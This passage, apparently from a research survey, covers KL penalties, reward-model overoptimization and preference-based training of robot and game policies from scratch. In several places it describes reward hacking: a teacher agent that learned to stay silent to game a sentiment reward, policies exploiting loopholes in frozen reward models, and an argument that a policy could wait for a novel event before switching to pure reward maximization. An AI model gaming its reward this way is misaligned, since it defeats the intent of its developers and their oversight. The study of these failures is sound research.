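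Only one of the textbook's two reasons for the penalty still holds when the starting policy has no useful behaviour to preserve. Suppose people compare clips of a robot flailing at random, and a reward model is trained on their choices. If the robot stays close to its starting policy, the reward model will score it fairly accurately, but the robot will keep flailing. To do anything useful, it has to move away from that policy, into behaviour the reward model wasn't trained on.

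Instead of keeping the policy close to its starting point, developers can keep updating the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) notes that this can be costly, which is one reason developers use a KL penalty instead. They can't substitute a KL penalty in this way when the starting policy has no useful prior.

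### When the policy leaves the demonstrations

Many control policies start from behaviour cloning on a few dozen demonstrations, rather than from broad pretraining or random weights. Rudner and colleagues found that such a policy can be a bad guide in unfamiliar situations. They trained with task rewards instead of human comparisons, but the penalty for moving away from the starting policy works the same way.

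A cloned robot policy often outputs a bell curve over actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If the policy in training has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence for a single action is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

The penalty for moving the policy's mean $\mu$ away from the reference mean $\mu_0$ is $(\mu-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is the reference's standard deviation. If the means differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 when $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, but 50 when $\sigma_0$ is 0.05.

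Rudner and colleagues cloned a policy from 25 demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, and found that its standard deviation, $\sigma_0$, collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrated paths. It should have been large there, because the demonstrations give no guidance in those situations. As a result, the penalty pulled hardest towards the reference policy where that policy had learned least.

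One experiment compared several reference policies that had the same mean action, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in their uncertainty. When standard neural-network methods supplied the uncertainty, the policies trained against these references reached success rates of at most 20% and then got worse. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, the trained policy reached a success rate of nearly 100%.

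Appropriate uncertainty creates a different problem, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An ideal imitator can't rule much out in a new situation, so the KL penalty is weak there. For example, a human demonstrator might behave normally until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Past demonstrations can't rule this out, so a perfect Bayesian imitator must give it some probability, and more if the event and the reward are simple to describe. A policy can therefore wait for such an event and switch to maximizing reward with only a modest, one-off KL penalty. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

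In another experiment, an agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by the open language model Mixtral, replied with positive sentiment. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. The first few silences used much of the budget, but once the pattern was established, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used little more of it. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it rated the untuned model's better 89% of the time.

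A robot might similarly diverge from the starting policy when it enters a bad routine, then repeat that routine with little further divergence for the rest of a rollout. The total divergence over a rollout would then be a better warning sign than the average per step.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the demonstrator, and asks for help with the remaining probability. They prove that, with high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the real demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute it efficiently, so the idea remains untested. The silent teacher was useless but not dangerous, and the pessimistic theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no real system matches.

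Rudner and colleagues want the reference policy to allow a wide range of actions in unfamiliar situations so that the robot can explore. Cohen and colleagues worry that the robot might also use that freedom to behave in unwanted ways. Broader pretraining should help with both concerns because fewer situations would be unfamiliar.

A control policy may take actions similar to the starting policy's and still end up in very different situations. For example, a slightly different steering angle can put a car in a ditch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares penalizing changes in action probabilities with penalizing changes in the situations a policy visits, using environments designed to have exploitable rewards. Penalizing changes in the situations visited led to better true performance in every environment. Penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some of them, either allowing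 the policy to exploit the reward or preventing much improvement.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach. It defines reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The weaker the correlation between the learned reward and the true one under the reference policy, the stronger the penalty should be. Even a guarantee against reward hacking in this sense would be worth little for a policy that starts from random weights, because it would only ensure that the policy does no worse than random.

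### Errors too large for the penalty

In the cup example, an informative prior and a $\beta$ of 0.5 contained the exploit partly because the reward model's mistake was modest. If the reward model had rated the exploit at 6 instead of 2, the tuned policy would have chosen it 85% of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a score falls more slowly than any exponential as the score rises. It proves that some policies can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, even though their true performance may be no better than the reference policy's.

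A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the starting policy by very occasionally producing an enormous score. Suppose the starting policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds more than 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.02 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

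Kwa and colleagues also give the main reasons not to worry too much about current reward models. The scores they sampled from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for text that one of the models badly overrated. Producing the best text they found in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Developers can also rule out this failure by capping the reward, although a cap can distort tasks in which very large gains and losses matter.

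But light-tailed errors don't make a reward model safe. If the errors were light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality had no upper limit, loosening the penalty would eventually make the policy arbitrarily good. In experiments, however, performance often peaks and then falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors are related to quality, so that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

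### How far a policy can safely move

The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human raters, much as a scripted teacher does in control experiments, and smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. This let Gao and colleagues track the true score while they optimized the learned one. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gain in true score closely followed

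$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at $d=a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models with DPO and two related methods. Performance again rose and then fell as they let the models diverge further from the starting policy. With the loosest settings, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

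One finding from Gao and colleagues fits poorly with the anchoring claim. The KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy, and its effect was like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Over-optimization was similar at all the penalty weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

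So the penalty may do little more than limit how far the policy moves. The prior still matters a great deal, because it determines how far the policy has to move. If a starting policy succeeds with probability $p$, a policy that always succeeds must have a KL divergence from it of at least $\ln(1/p)$. For the earlier task with 20 decisions in a row, that is about 2 nats if the starting policy gets each decision right 90% of the time, and about 14 nats if it gets each right 50% of the time. The weaker policy has to move much further from the behaviour its reward model was trained on, even if both reward models are equally good.

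More comparisons extend the safe distance, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $q$ the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ above the average. Increasing $K$ beyond roughly $\ln(qM)$ therefore brings little further gain and risks over-optimization.

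Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model again in place of people. The best achievable gain grew as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which fitted the results much better than $\sqrt{M}$. If $q$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the safe KL budget, from about 7 nats to about 14. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

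These numbers imply that the weaker policy would need about a million comparisons, which is surely too pessimistic for many control tasks. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated and that people choose the comparisons in advance. In practice, a rater can reward partial progress and compare new rollouts as the policy improves.

Gradient regularization might help policies that have no prior worth staying close to. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in behaviour causes a large change in score. Ackermann and colleagues, who propose it as an alternative to the KL penalty, note that some recent language models were trained on rule-based rewards without that penalty, but that omitting it is riskier with learned rewards. Gradient regularization worked better than a KL penalty in their language-model experiments. The supporting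 theory assumes continuous actions, like a robot's, but it doesn't cover a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

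## Can human comparisons train a control policy from scratch?

Human comparisons can train a control policy from scratch, at least in simulation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues started every policy from random weights, and most of the policies learned their tasks from a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. Preference training therefore does not strictly require a pretrained policy. But those tasks suited the method unusually well, and later researchers have mostly made it work on harder tasks by adding some prior knowledge.

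### The 2017 method

The policy trains on the reward model's predictions. At the same time, people compare pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model trains on their answers. A person can choose one clip, call a tie or say that the clips can't be compared.

The reward model is an average of several networks, and people compare the pairs of clips on which those networks disagree most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The model also includes a 10% chance that any answer is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

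At first the person compares clips of an untrained policy. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons for the simulated robots this way, and the first 500 for each Atari game. They also removed hints about the task. A simulated robot's run normally ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. The researchers removed these early endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screens, so the policy could learn what to do only from the comparisons.

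The policies did get a small bonus for acting randomly, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy.

### What the policies learned

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and reaching for a target, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so all 700 took less than an hour. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

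The human results are less certain than the scripted ones because each comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the tasks.

Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human answers per game.

| Games | Result, compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Matched or came close with 3,300 scripted answers |
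| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close with scripted answers, but more slowly; with human answers, the policy never got past Qbert's first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot with scripted answers but never caught up |
| Enduro | Did better with human answers |

Qbert may have failed because short clips of it are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars. A policy that drives at random rarely passes any, so training made little progress whether it used the true score or scripted answers based on that score. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the policy some of the guidance that a prior might have provided.

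The researchers also taught policies new behaviours by answering the queries themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 answers. The training took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro policy learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

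### Why a random start was enough

Bad behaviour took little time or money in simulation. The simulator ran seventy hours of experience much faster than real time, whereas a physical robot would have needed about three days of nonstop jumping and falling. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 human answers cost about $36, assuming the US minimum wage.

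Short clips of these tasks also show progress, even when the policy is terrible. Contractors comparing clips of the hopping robot were instructed to choose the one in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Two clips of random flailing usually differ in at least one of these ways, and moving slightly to the right is a step towards running.

The robot tasks also had simple rewards. The true reward was at most a quadratic function of the policy's observations, which a small network can learn from a few hundred comparisons. A reward for keeping a kitchen tidy would be much harder to learn.

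Finally, the researchers kept collecting answers as the policy changed. When they instead collected all the answers at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

### Games where comparisons alone failed

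Random exploration is not enough when a policy has to do many things right before anything good happens. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested nine games, including three chosen because they are hard to explore. In one of these, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past several hazards and reach a key before scoring.

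With comparisons alone, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even after 6,800 answers. On Hero, extra answers didn't help. These answers came from a scripted teacher, so rater error can't explain the failures. The policy probably failed because the teacher had almost nothing to compare. The teacher could penalise clips in which the game ended, but any other two clips without points were tied, and a policy that never scores produces mostly clips like these.

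Ibarz and colleagues then gave the policy a prior by first training it to imitate an expert game tester. This helped greatly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Qbert, a policy with demonstrations and 1,100 answers did better than one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, made a clear difference.

On most of the other games, demonstrations made little difference. On Enduro they hurt performance, because the expert wasn't very good at the game. These results roughly fit the selection claim, which predicts that a prior helps most where random play almost never finds a reward. But the experiment doesn't isolate selection, because the demonstrations also acted as an anchor: they stayed in the training data throughout, and an extra loss kept favouring the expert's actions.

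Imitation alone was not enough either. Adding about 1,000 comparisons produced policies that beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games.

Without demonstrations, the three exploration games are also very hard for reinforcement learning on the true score, so these failures should not be blamed on preference training in particular. Preference training has the same difficulty because it replaces the reward, but the policy must still find good behaviour by trial and error.

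Human raters can't always make up for this as they did on Enduro. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, contractors preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but their answers created "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating something useless instead of exploring.

The same researchers also ran a stricter version of the Pong test. They took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new policy against it from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its real score collapsed. The reward model had these loopholes even though it had learned from all the answers given during a full run, including many about a competent policy. When the teacher kept answering during training, any exploitation was temporary, because the teacher could mark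 down the bad behaviour as soon as it became common.

### Exploring before the first question

Demonstrations put human behaviour into the policy. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried something weaker, which was to let the policy practise moving around before anyone judged it. Clips of a random policy are repetitive and hard to compare, so the first answers are partly wasted. During a short exploration phase, PEBBLE therefore rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations:

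$$r_{\mathrm{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert.$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the situations the policy has visited. The reward is large when the current situation is far from any the policy has visited, and very negative when the policy keeps returning to the same one.

The exploration phase teaches the policy nothing about what people want, so it provides a much poorer prior than a language model has. But when Lee and colleagues added it to their version of the 2017 method, results improved on two of three walking and running tasks. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, rescoring all of it whenever the reward model changes. With 1,400 scripted answers, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward on all three tasks.

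PEBBLE taught the one-legged robot a backflip from 50 answers given by the researchers, compared with 900 in 2017. That isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is large. The researchers also used human answers to fix a standard hand-written reward. A simulated two-legged robot trained on that reward had reached the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 answers got it to use both.

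Robot arms were harder to train. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At four seconds each, a person would need about 28 hours to provide them. They also point out that some arm tasks come in stages, so people can't give feedback on where the robot puts a block until it has learned to grasp the block.

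### Putting the prior in the reward

Hejna and Sadigh left the policy without a prior and pretrained the reward model instead. They reasoned that comparisons about opening windows and drawers should help a reward model learn what counts as opening a door. Their method looks for starting parameters $\psi$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big),$$

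where $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the comparisons for earlier task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\alpha$ is a step size. The expression $\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i)$ gives the parameters after one training step on task $i$. The method therefore favours a reward model that becomes accurate on a task after very little training, even if it isn't accurate beforehand.

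After pretraining on ten tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's method reached close to 100% success on almost all of six new tasks, using a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE originally used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that smaller number. Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies from real users' answers and tested the method on a physical Franka Panda arm.

So a reward model trained on earlier tasks can sometimes make up for a policy trained from scratch, but someone has to supply comparisons for those earlier tasks. In the benchmark experiments, these came from known reward functions, which a new household robot wouldn't have.

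Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, need less preparation. They start with a rough guess at the reward, $r^0$, and use comparisons to learn a correction, $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The guess can be a formula that a person or a language model writes, or a reward that another algorithm infers from demonstrations. For a robot arm, it might be minus the distance between the gripper and the object. This leaves out part of almost any task, but it gets the arm to the object early in training, where people can usefully compare its behaviour.

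The clearest example is a task in which an arm picks up a block and moves it to a target. Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with a scripted teacher and then ran them on a real Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps and about 8,000 answers from the teacher, PEBBLE's policies never succeeded. Policies that also had the distance formula succeeded 95% of the time. The teacher's reward already included the distance from gripper to block, so the formula added no new information about the goal but made part of it available from the first step.

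One result complicates this explanation. On a button-pressing task, the method still reached 100% success when the researchers reversed the sign of the guess so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour. The correction network receives the guess as an input and can learn that low values go with preferred clips. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network a useful measurement, whether or not the guess rewards the right behaviour.

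Cao and colleagues also tested the method with five volunteers, who gave 400 answers about a simulated arm opening a window. The policy with the distance formula learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. This result is encouraging because 400 answers is a realistic number, but it covers only one easy task. The interface also displayed each clip's total reward, so the volunteers weren't judging from the video alone.

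### From simulation to real arms

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase and adds two changes. It selects pairs of clips for comparison in which the arm clearly moves, in a different direction in each clip. It also gives the policy a bonus for visiting places that are common in the comparison data but that the policy has rarely explored. These changes raised PEBBLE's average success on six simulated tasks from 53% to 86%.

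The table shows the results of adding SENIOR to another algorithm, Meta-Reward-Net, and moving the policies to a real UR5 arm. Each method's best policy from several training runs had 20 trials.

| Task | Meta-Reward-Net: simulated | Meta-Reward-Net: real | With SENIOR: simulated | With SENIOR: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 95% | 55% | 100% | 85% |
| Close a door | 95% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
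| Open a box | 85% | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| Close a box | 60% | 30% | 100% | 60% |

These are good results for policies that started from random weights, but they don't show that a physical robot could learn this way. Ni and colleagues rebuilt the simulator to match the real setup and trained the policies there. The real arm only ran the trained policies, using markers and a depth camera to locate each object.

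### How much of this involved real people?

Evaluations of "human feedback" methods commonly use a scripted teacher instead of a person, as Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method, VOTP, is a useful test of this practice because they ran it with both scripted and human teachers.

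VOTP learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour rather than from scratch, and it needs only about ten comparisons. A video model pretrained on clips of everyday human activity then finds similar pairs among thousands of unlabelled ones and copies the answers to them.

On four simulated arm tasks, human and scripted answers worked almost equally well, with average success rates of 67.2% and 67.6%. On three walking and hopping datasets, human answers did somewhat worse, averaging 86.5 compared with 93.4. On a fourth, Luu and colleagues used human answers in their main results because scripted ones didn't work, however many they used. They also trained a real arm from human answers. With five comparisons, it lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with two for behaviour cloning. But the arm also had 40 recorded attempts to learn from, about half of them successful.

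| Study | Scripted answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Repeated runs on the standard tasks | One run per standard task, plus new behaviours such as the backflip |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Most experiments | Contractors, only for policies with demonstrations |
| Lee and colleagues | All benchmark results | The researchers, with 50 to 200 answers per behaviour |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Main benchmark results | Users, for some policies |
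| Cao and colleagues | Main simulated tasks and all real-arm policies | Five volunteers on one simulated task |
| Ni and colleagues | All results | None |
| Luu and colleagues | Most benchmark results | Eight benchmark datasets and two real-arm tasks |

Earlier comparisons also found that people usually did a little worse than the script. On the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, human answers were generally between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful, but people did better than the script on a four-legged robot because they had been told to prefer clips where it stood upright. Ibarz and colleagues found that people and scripts gave similar results on most games, but people did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

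Raters' mistakes can do a lot of harm when there is no prior. Cao and colleagues made a scripted teacher give the wrong answer 10% of the time on the button-pressing task. Meta-Reward-Net succeeded in 16% of attempts, but adding a hand-written guess at the reward raised this to 99%. With 15% wrong answers, it succeeded in 2% of attempts without the guess and 46% with it. Prior knowledge can therefore reduce the harm from unreliable raters as well as the number of answers they need to give.

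A scripted teacher can also detect differences that people can't. In the block-picking task, the reward for being near the block is 0.54 per step when the gripper is five centimetres away and 0.46 at six. Other things being equal, the script will always choose the closer gripper, while a person watching a short clip might well call it a tie. So success with a scripted teacher is weak evidence about how many answers a person would have to give.

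## What changes when a game policy is first trained on human play?

A game policy that has already learned to imitate people may need very few comparisons to learn which behaviour its developers want. In the console game Bleeding Edge, Jelley and colleagues found that about 100 comparisons were enough to teach such a policy a task that a random policy never completes. But training went much worse on a nearly identical task, because the policy almost never did the right thing from half of its starting points.

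### From recorded play to a usable policy

Bleeding Edge is a four-against-four team game. On the map in the experiment, players start at one of four points on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads, which throw them to different parts of the main island. Jelley and colleagues wanted a policy that always used one particular pad. A good player can reach that pad in about ten seconds.

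The task is easy for a person but hard for an untrained network. Ten times a second, the policy receives an image of the game and has to set 12 buttons and two joysticks. A policy that sets them at random rarely leaves the starting area, and its success rate is 0%.

Jelley and colleagues therefore trained a network with 103 million parameters to predict players' controller inputs, much as a language model predicts the next token. The training data came from 9,875 hours of ordinary play. It included play by novices, every part of a match and all 13 of the game's characters, so only a small part of it involved jump pads.

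The resulting base policy reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 test episodes. It favoured the middle pad, as human players do. Some of its failures probably came from differences between the recordings and the test. For example, the policy began each test with no memory of earlier play, whereas the recordings included an opening animation.

Next, training the policy to copy 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised its success rate to 89% without using any preference data. The policy now used all three pads about equally, so it could reach the wanted pad but did not favor it.

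The 300 runs contain less than an hour of play. When trained from scratch on these runs alone, without the other 9,875 hours, the same network still reached a pad about 80% of the time, but its behaviour was much less varied. It reached the left pad in fewer than 10% of its runs, compared with over 30% for the pretrained policy.

The pretrained policy also seemed better at recovering from mistakes. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it sometimes turned round and tried again, although none of the 300 runs showed anyone doing this. The policy trained from scratch kept running into the wall. This is anecdotal, but it is what one would hope for from a broad prior.

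### A hundred comparisons

A scripted teacher then compared runs of the fine-tuned policy. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher.

The researchers compared every possible pair in a set of runs, which produces many comparisons from little behaviour. A set of 15 runs gives 105 comparisons. A set of 1,000 gives almost 500,000, though these amount to only one ranking of the 1,000 runs.

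Jelley and colleagues built two kinds of reward model. One took as input the fine-tuned policy's internal features, which summarise the policy's past inputs. The other used random projections of the images, which are fixed random mixtures of the pixel values. With about 100 comparisons, the model using the policy's features reached over 90% accuracy on runs outside its training data. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

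Reward models that used random projections did worse with every amount of data. When the target was the right pad, more comparisons reduced their accuracy to about 20%, much worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues suspect that these models learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, because most successful runs to the right pad began there.

So having little preference data was a much smaller problem with a pretrained policy. This fits the results of Hejna and Sadigh, who pretrained the reward model on other tasks and also needed far fewer answers. But random projections are a weak comparison. The policy's features covered about three seconds of play, while each random projection covered a single image, and the researchers didn't test a reward model that learned its own features from the images. Some of the advantage may therefore come from memory, or from trained features of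 any kind, rather than from human play.

### Why going right was harder than going left

The policy then played 9,600 episodes, which took about a day. After each one, the reward model gave the whole run a single score, $\hat r(\tau)$, scaled to lie between about 0 and 1. Training minimized

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(\tau)\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid o_{\le t})\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's action at step $t$ and $o_{\le t}$ is what it has recently seen. Each update pushes up the probability of the actions in a run, and pushes harder when the run has a high score. A kind of run that never happens has no effect.

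When the target was the left pad, the policy learned to reach it consistently, even with a reward model trained on only 100 comparisons. More comparisons generally gave better results. When the target was the right pad, the policy still succeeded only about 40% of the time after a day.

Jelley and colleagues found the likely cause in the fine-tuned policy's earlier runs. The runs that reached the left pad had started from all four starting points in roughly equal numbers. Of the runs that reached the right pad, 84% had started from a single point on the left, and only 1% from the two points on the right.

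To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the fine-tuned policy starts half its runs on each side and reaches the right pad in 30% of all runs.

| Where the run begins | Chance of reaching the right pad | Successes per update (16 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand side | 59% | 4.8 |
| Right-hand side | 0.6% | 0.05 |

At first, then, the policy would succeed from the right-hand side only about once every 20 updates, and the whole day had only 600. If it mastered the left-hand starting points and learned nothing on the right, it would succeed in 50% of episodes, which is not far above the observed 40%.

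This is a natural test of coverage because the two targets shared a game, a network, a pretraining dataset, a teacher and a training budget, and the tasks seemed equally difficult. They clearly differed in how often the policy already succeeded from each starting point. An average success rate of 30%, which seems to give plenty of successes to select from, can include starting points where the policy almost always fails. The coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues would reflect those failures because it takes the largest ratio over all situations. For a policy that always reaches the right pad, the ratio is about 1.7 on the left-hand side and about 170 on the right.

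The reward model is a less likely cause, because it was about equally accurate for both pads when it used the policy's features. But the test runs presumably included very few successes from the right-hand side, so a reward model could misjudge those and still look accurate overall.

The researchers also applied the same reward models to the base policy, which had not yet copied the 300 runs. Its progress towards the two pads was more even, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. The demonstrations had improved the policy on average but made its behaviour less varied. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by training policies to keep a diverse set of strategies. In tests that included simple grid-world games, those policies reliably solved more starting configurations.

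Jelley and colleagues fixed the right-pad problem more simply. Before reinforcement learning, they used the reward model to pick the best 20% of the runs they had already collected, and trained the policy to copy them. With this extra step, the policy learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same training budget, and it also learned to go left faster.

It is a little surprising that this worked, because the best 200 of 1,000 runs would probably include only a handful of successes from the right-hand side, where the policy most needed examples to copy. Presumably it learned to head for the right pad from the left-hand starting points, and some of that carried over to the right-hand ones. A policy can therefore improve in situations where it has poor coverage by learning in others, much as some language models learned hard problems after practising on easier ones.

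### What the experiment can't settle

Jelley and colleagues also applied preference training to the network that had learned only from the 300 runs. The broadly pretrained policy did better than this network when the target was the left pad, but worse when it was the right pad. The results varied a lot between runs, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that coverage of the wanted behaviour matters more than the amount of pretraining.

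The experiment provides little evidence about anchoring. The researchers found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they froze all but the final layers of the network. Freezing most of a network also limits how far its behaviour can move, so the policy may have had an anchor anyway.

The experiment provides no evidence about deception, since the scripted teacher always knew which pad the policy had reached. A game designer might also care about something less clear-cut, such as whether the policy plays in an entertaining style. The task lasted ten seconds, and the researchers had years of recordings of the game. Few robot developers have similar recordings for their exact robot and setting.

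In December 2025, Jelley and colleagues revised the work into a position paper. They argue that developers should train agents the way they train language models, and they present the game experiment as a proof of concept, which seems like the right way to treat it.

### Millions of judgements in a virtual house

DeepMind ran a much larger test with real people. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), it trained agents that move around a simulated 3D house, handle objects and answer questions. The agents first imitated recordings in which one person gave instructions and another carried them out.

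People then gave instructions to the imitation agent in five-minute sessions. Raters watched the recordings and marked moments when the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake. For instance, they would give a positive mark when it picked up the right object and a negative mark when it dropped the object on the floor. Raters marked moments within one session because comparing two sessions would have been difficult, as each had its own conversation, room layout and tasks.

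These marks work as comparisons between an earlier and a later moment. If $U_t$ is the reward model's estimate of how well the session has gone up to time $t$, the probability that a person prefers a later moment $t'$ to an earlier moment $t$ is

$$\sigma(U_{t'}-U_t).$$

This again applies the Bradley-Terry formula, here to two times in the same run. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the estimate, $U_{t+1}-U_t$. Over a session these changes add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping an object if each drop lowers the estimate as much as the pickup raised it.

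The researchers trained the agent by recreating the start of a recorded session and replaying the human's instructions while the agent acted freely. This was much easier than training with live people, but the replayed human could not react to the agent, so the agent couldn't learn to ask a clarifying question and use the answer.

In live sessions, people judged the final agent successful 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for humans in the same role. It did significantly better than the agent trained only by imitation and finished tasks sooner.

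Most of this improvement over the imitation agent seems to come from the human feedback. On the task of putting one object next to another, further imitation training stopped helping after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. An imitation agent with 165 million parameters also did worse than the 71-million-parameter agent trained with feedback.

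In a better comparison, Abramson and colleagues kept the human prior but trained some agents with hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or counting. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on a standard set of requests taken from sessions with people. The learned reward was more useful for those requests because it covered the wide range of things people asked for.

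The experiment can't show how much the prior contributed, because no agent received human feedback without first imitating people. Human play also supplied the starting parameters for both the agent and the reward model, and the agent continued to imitate recorded play during reinforcement learning. This continued imitation helps keep the agent close to human play, like the demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues retained in their Atari training data.

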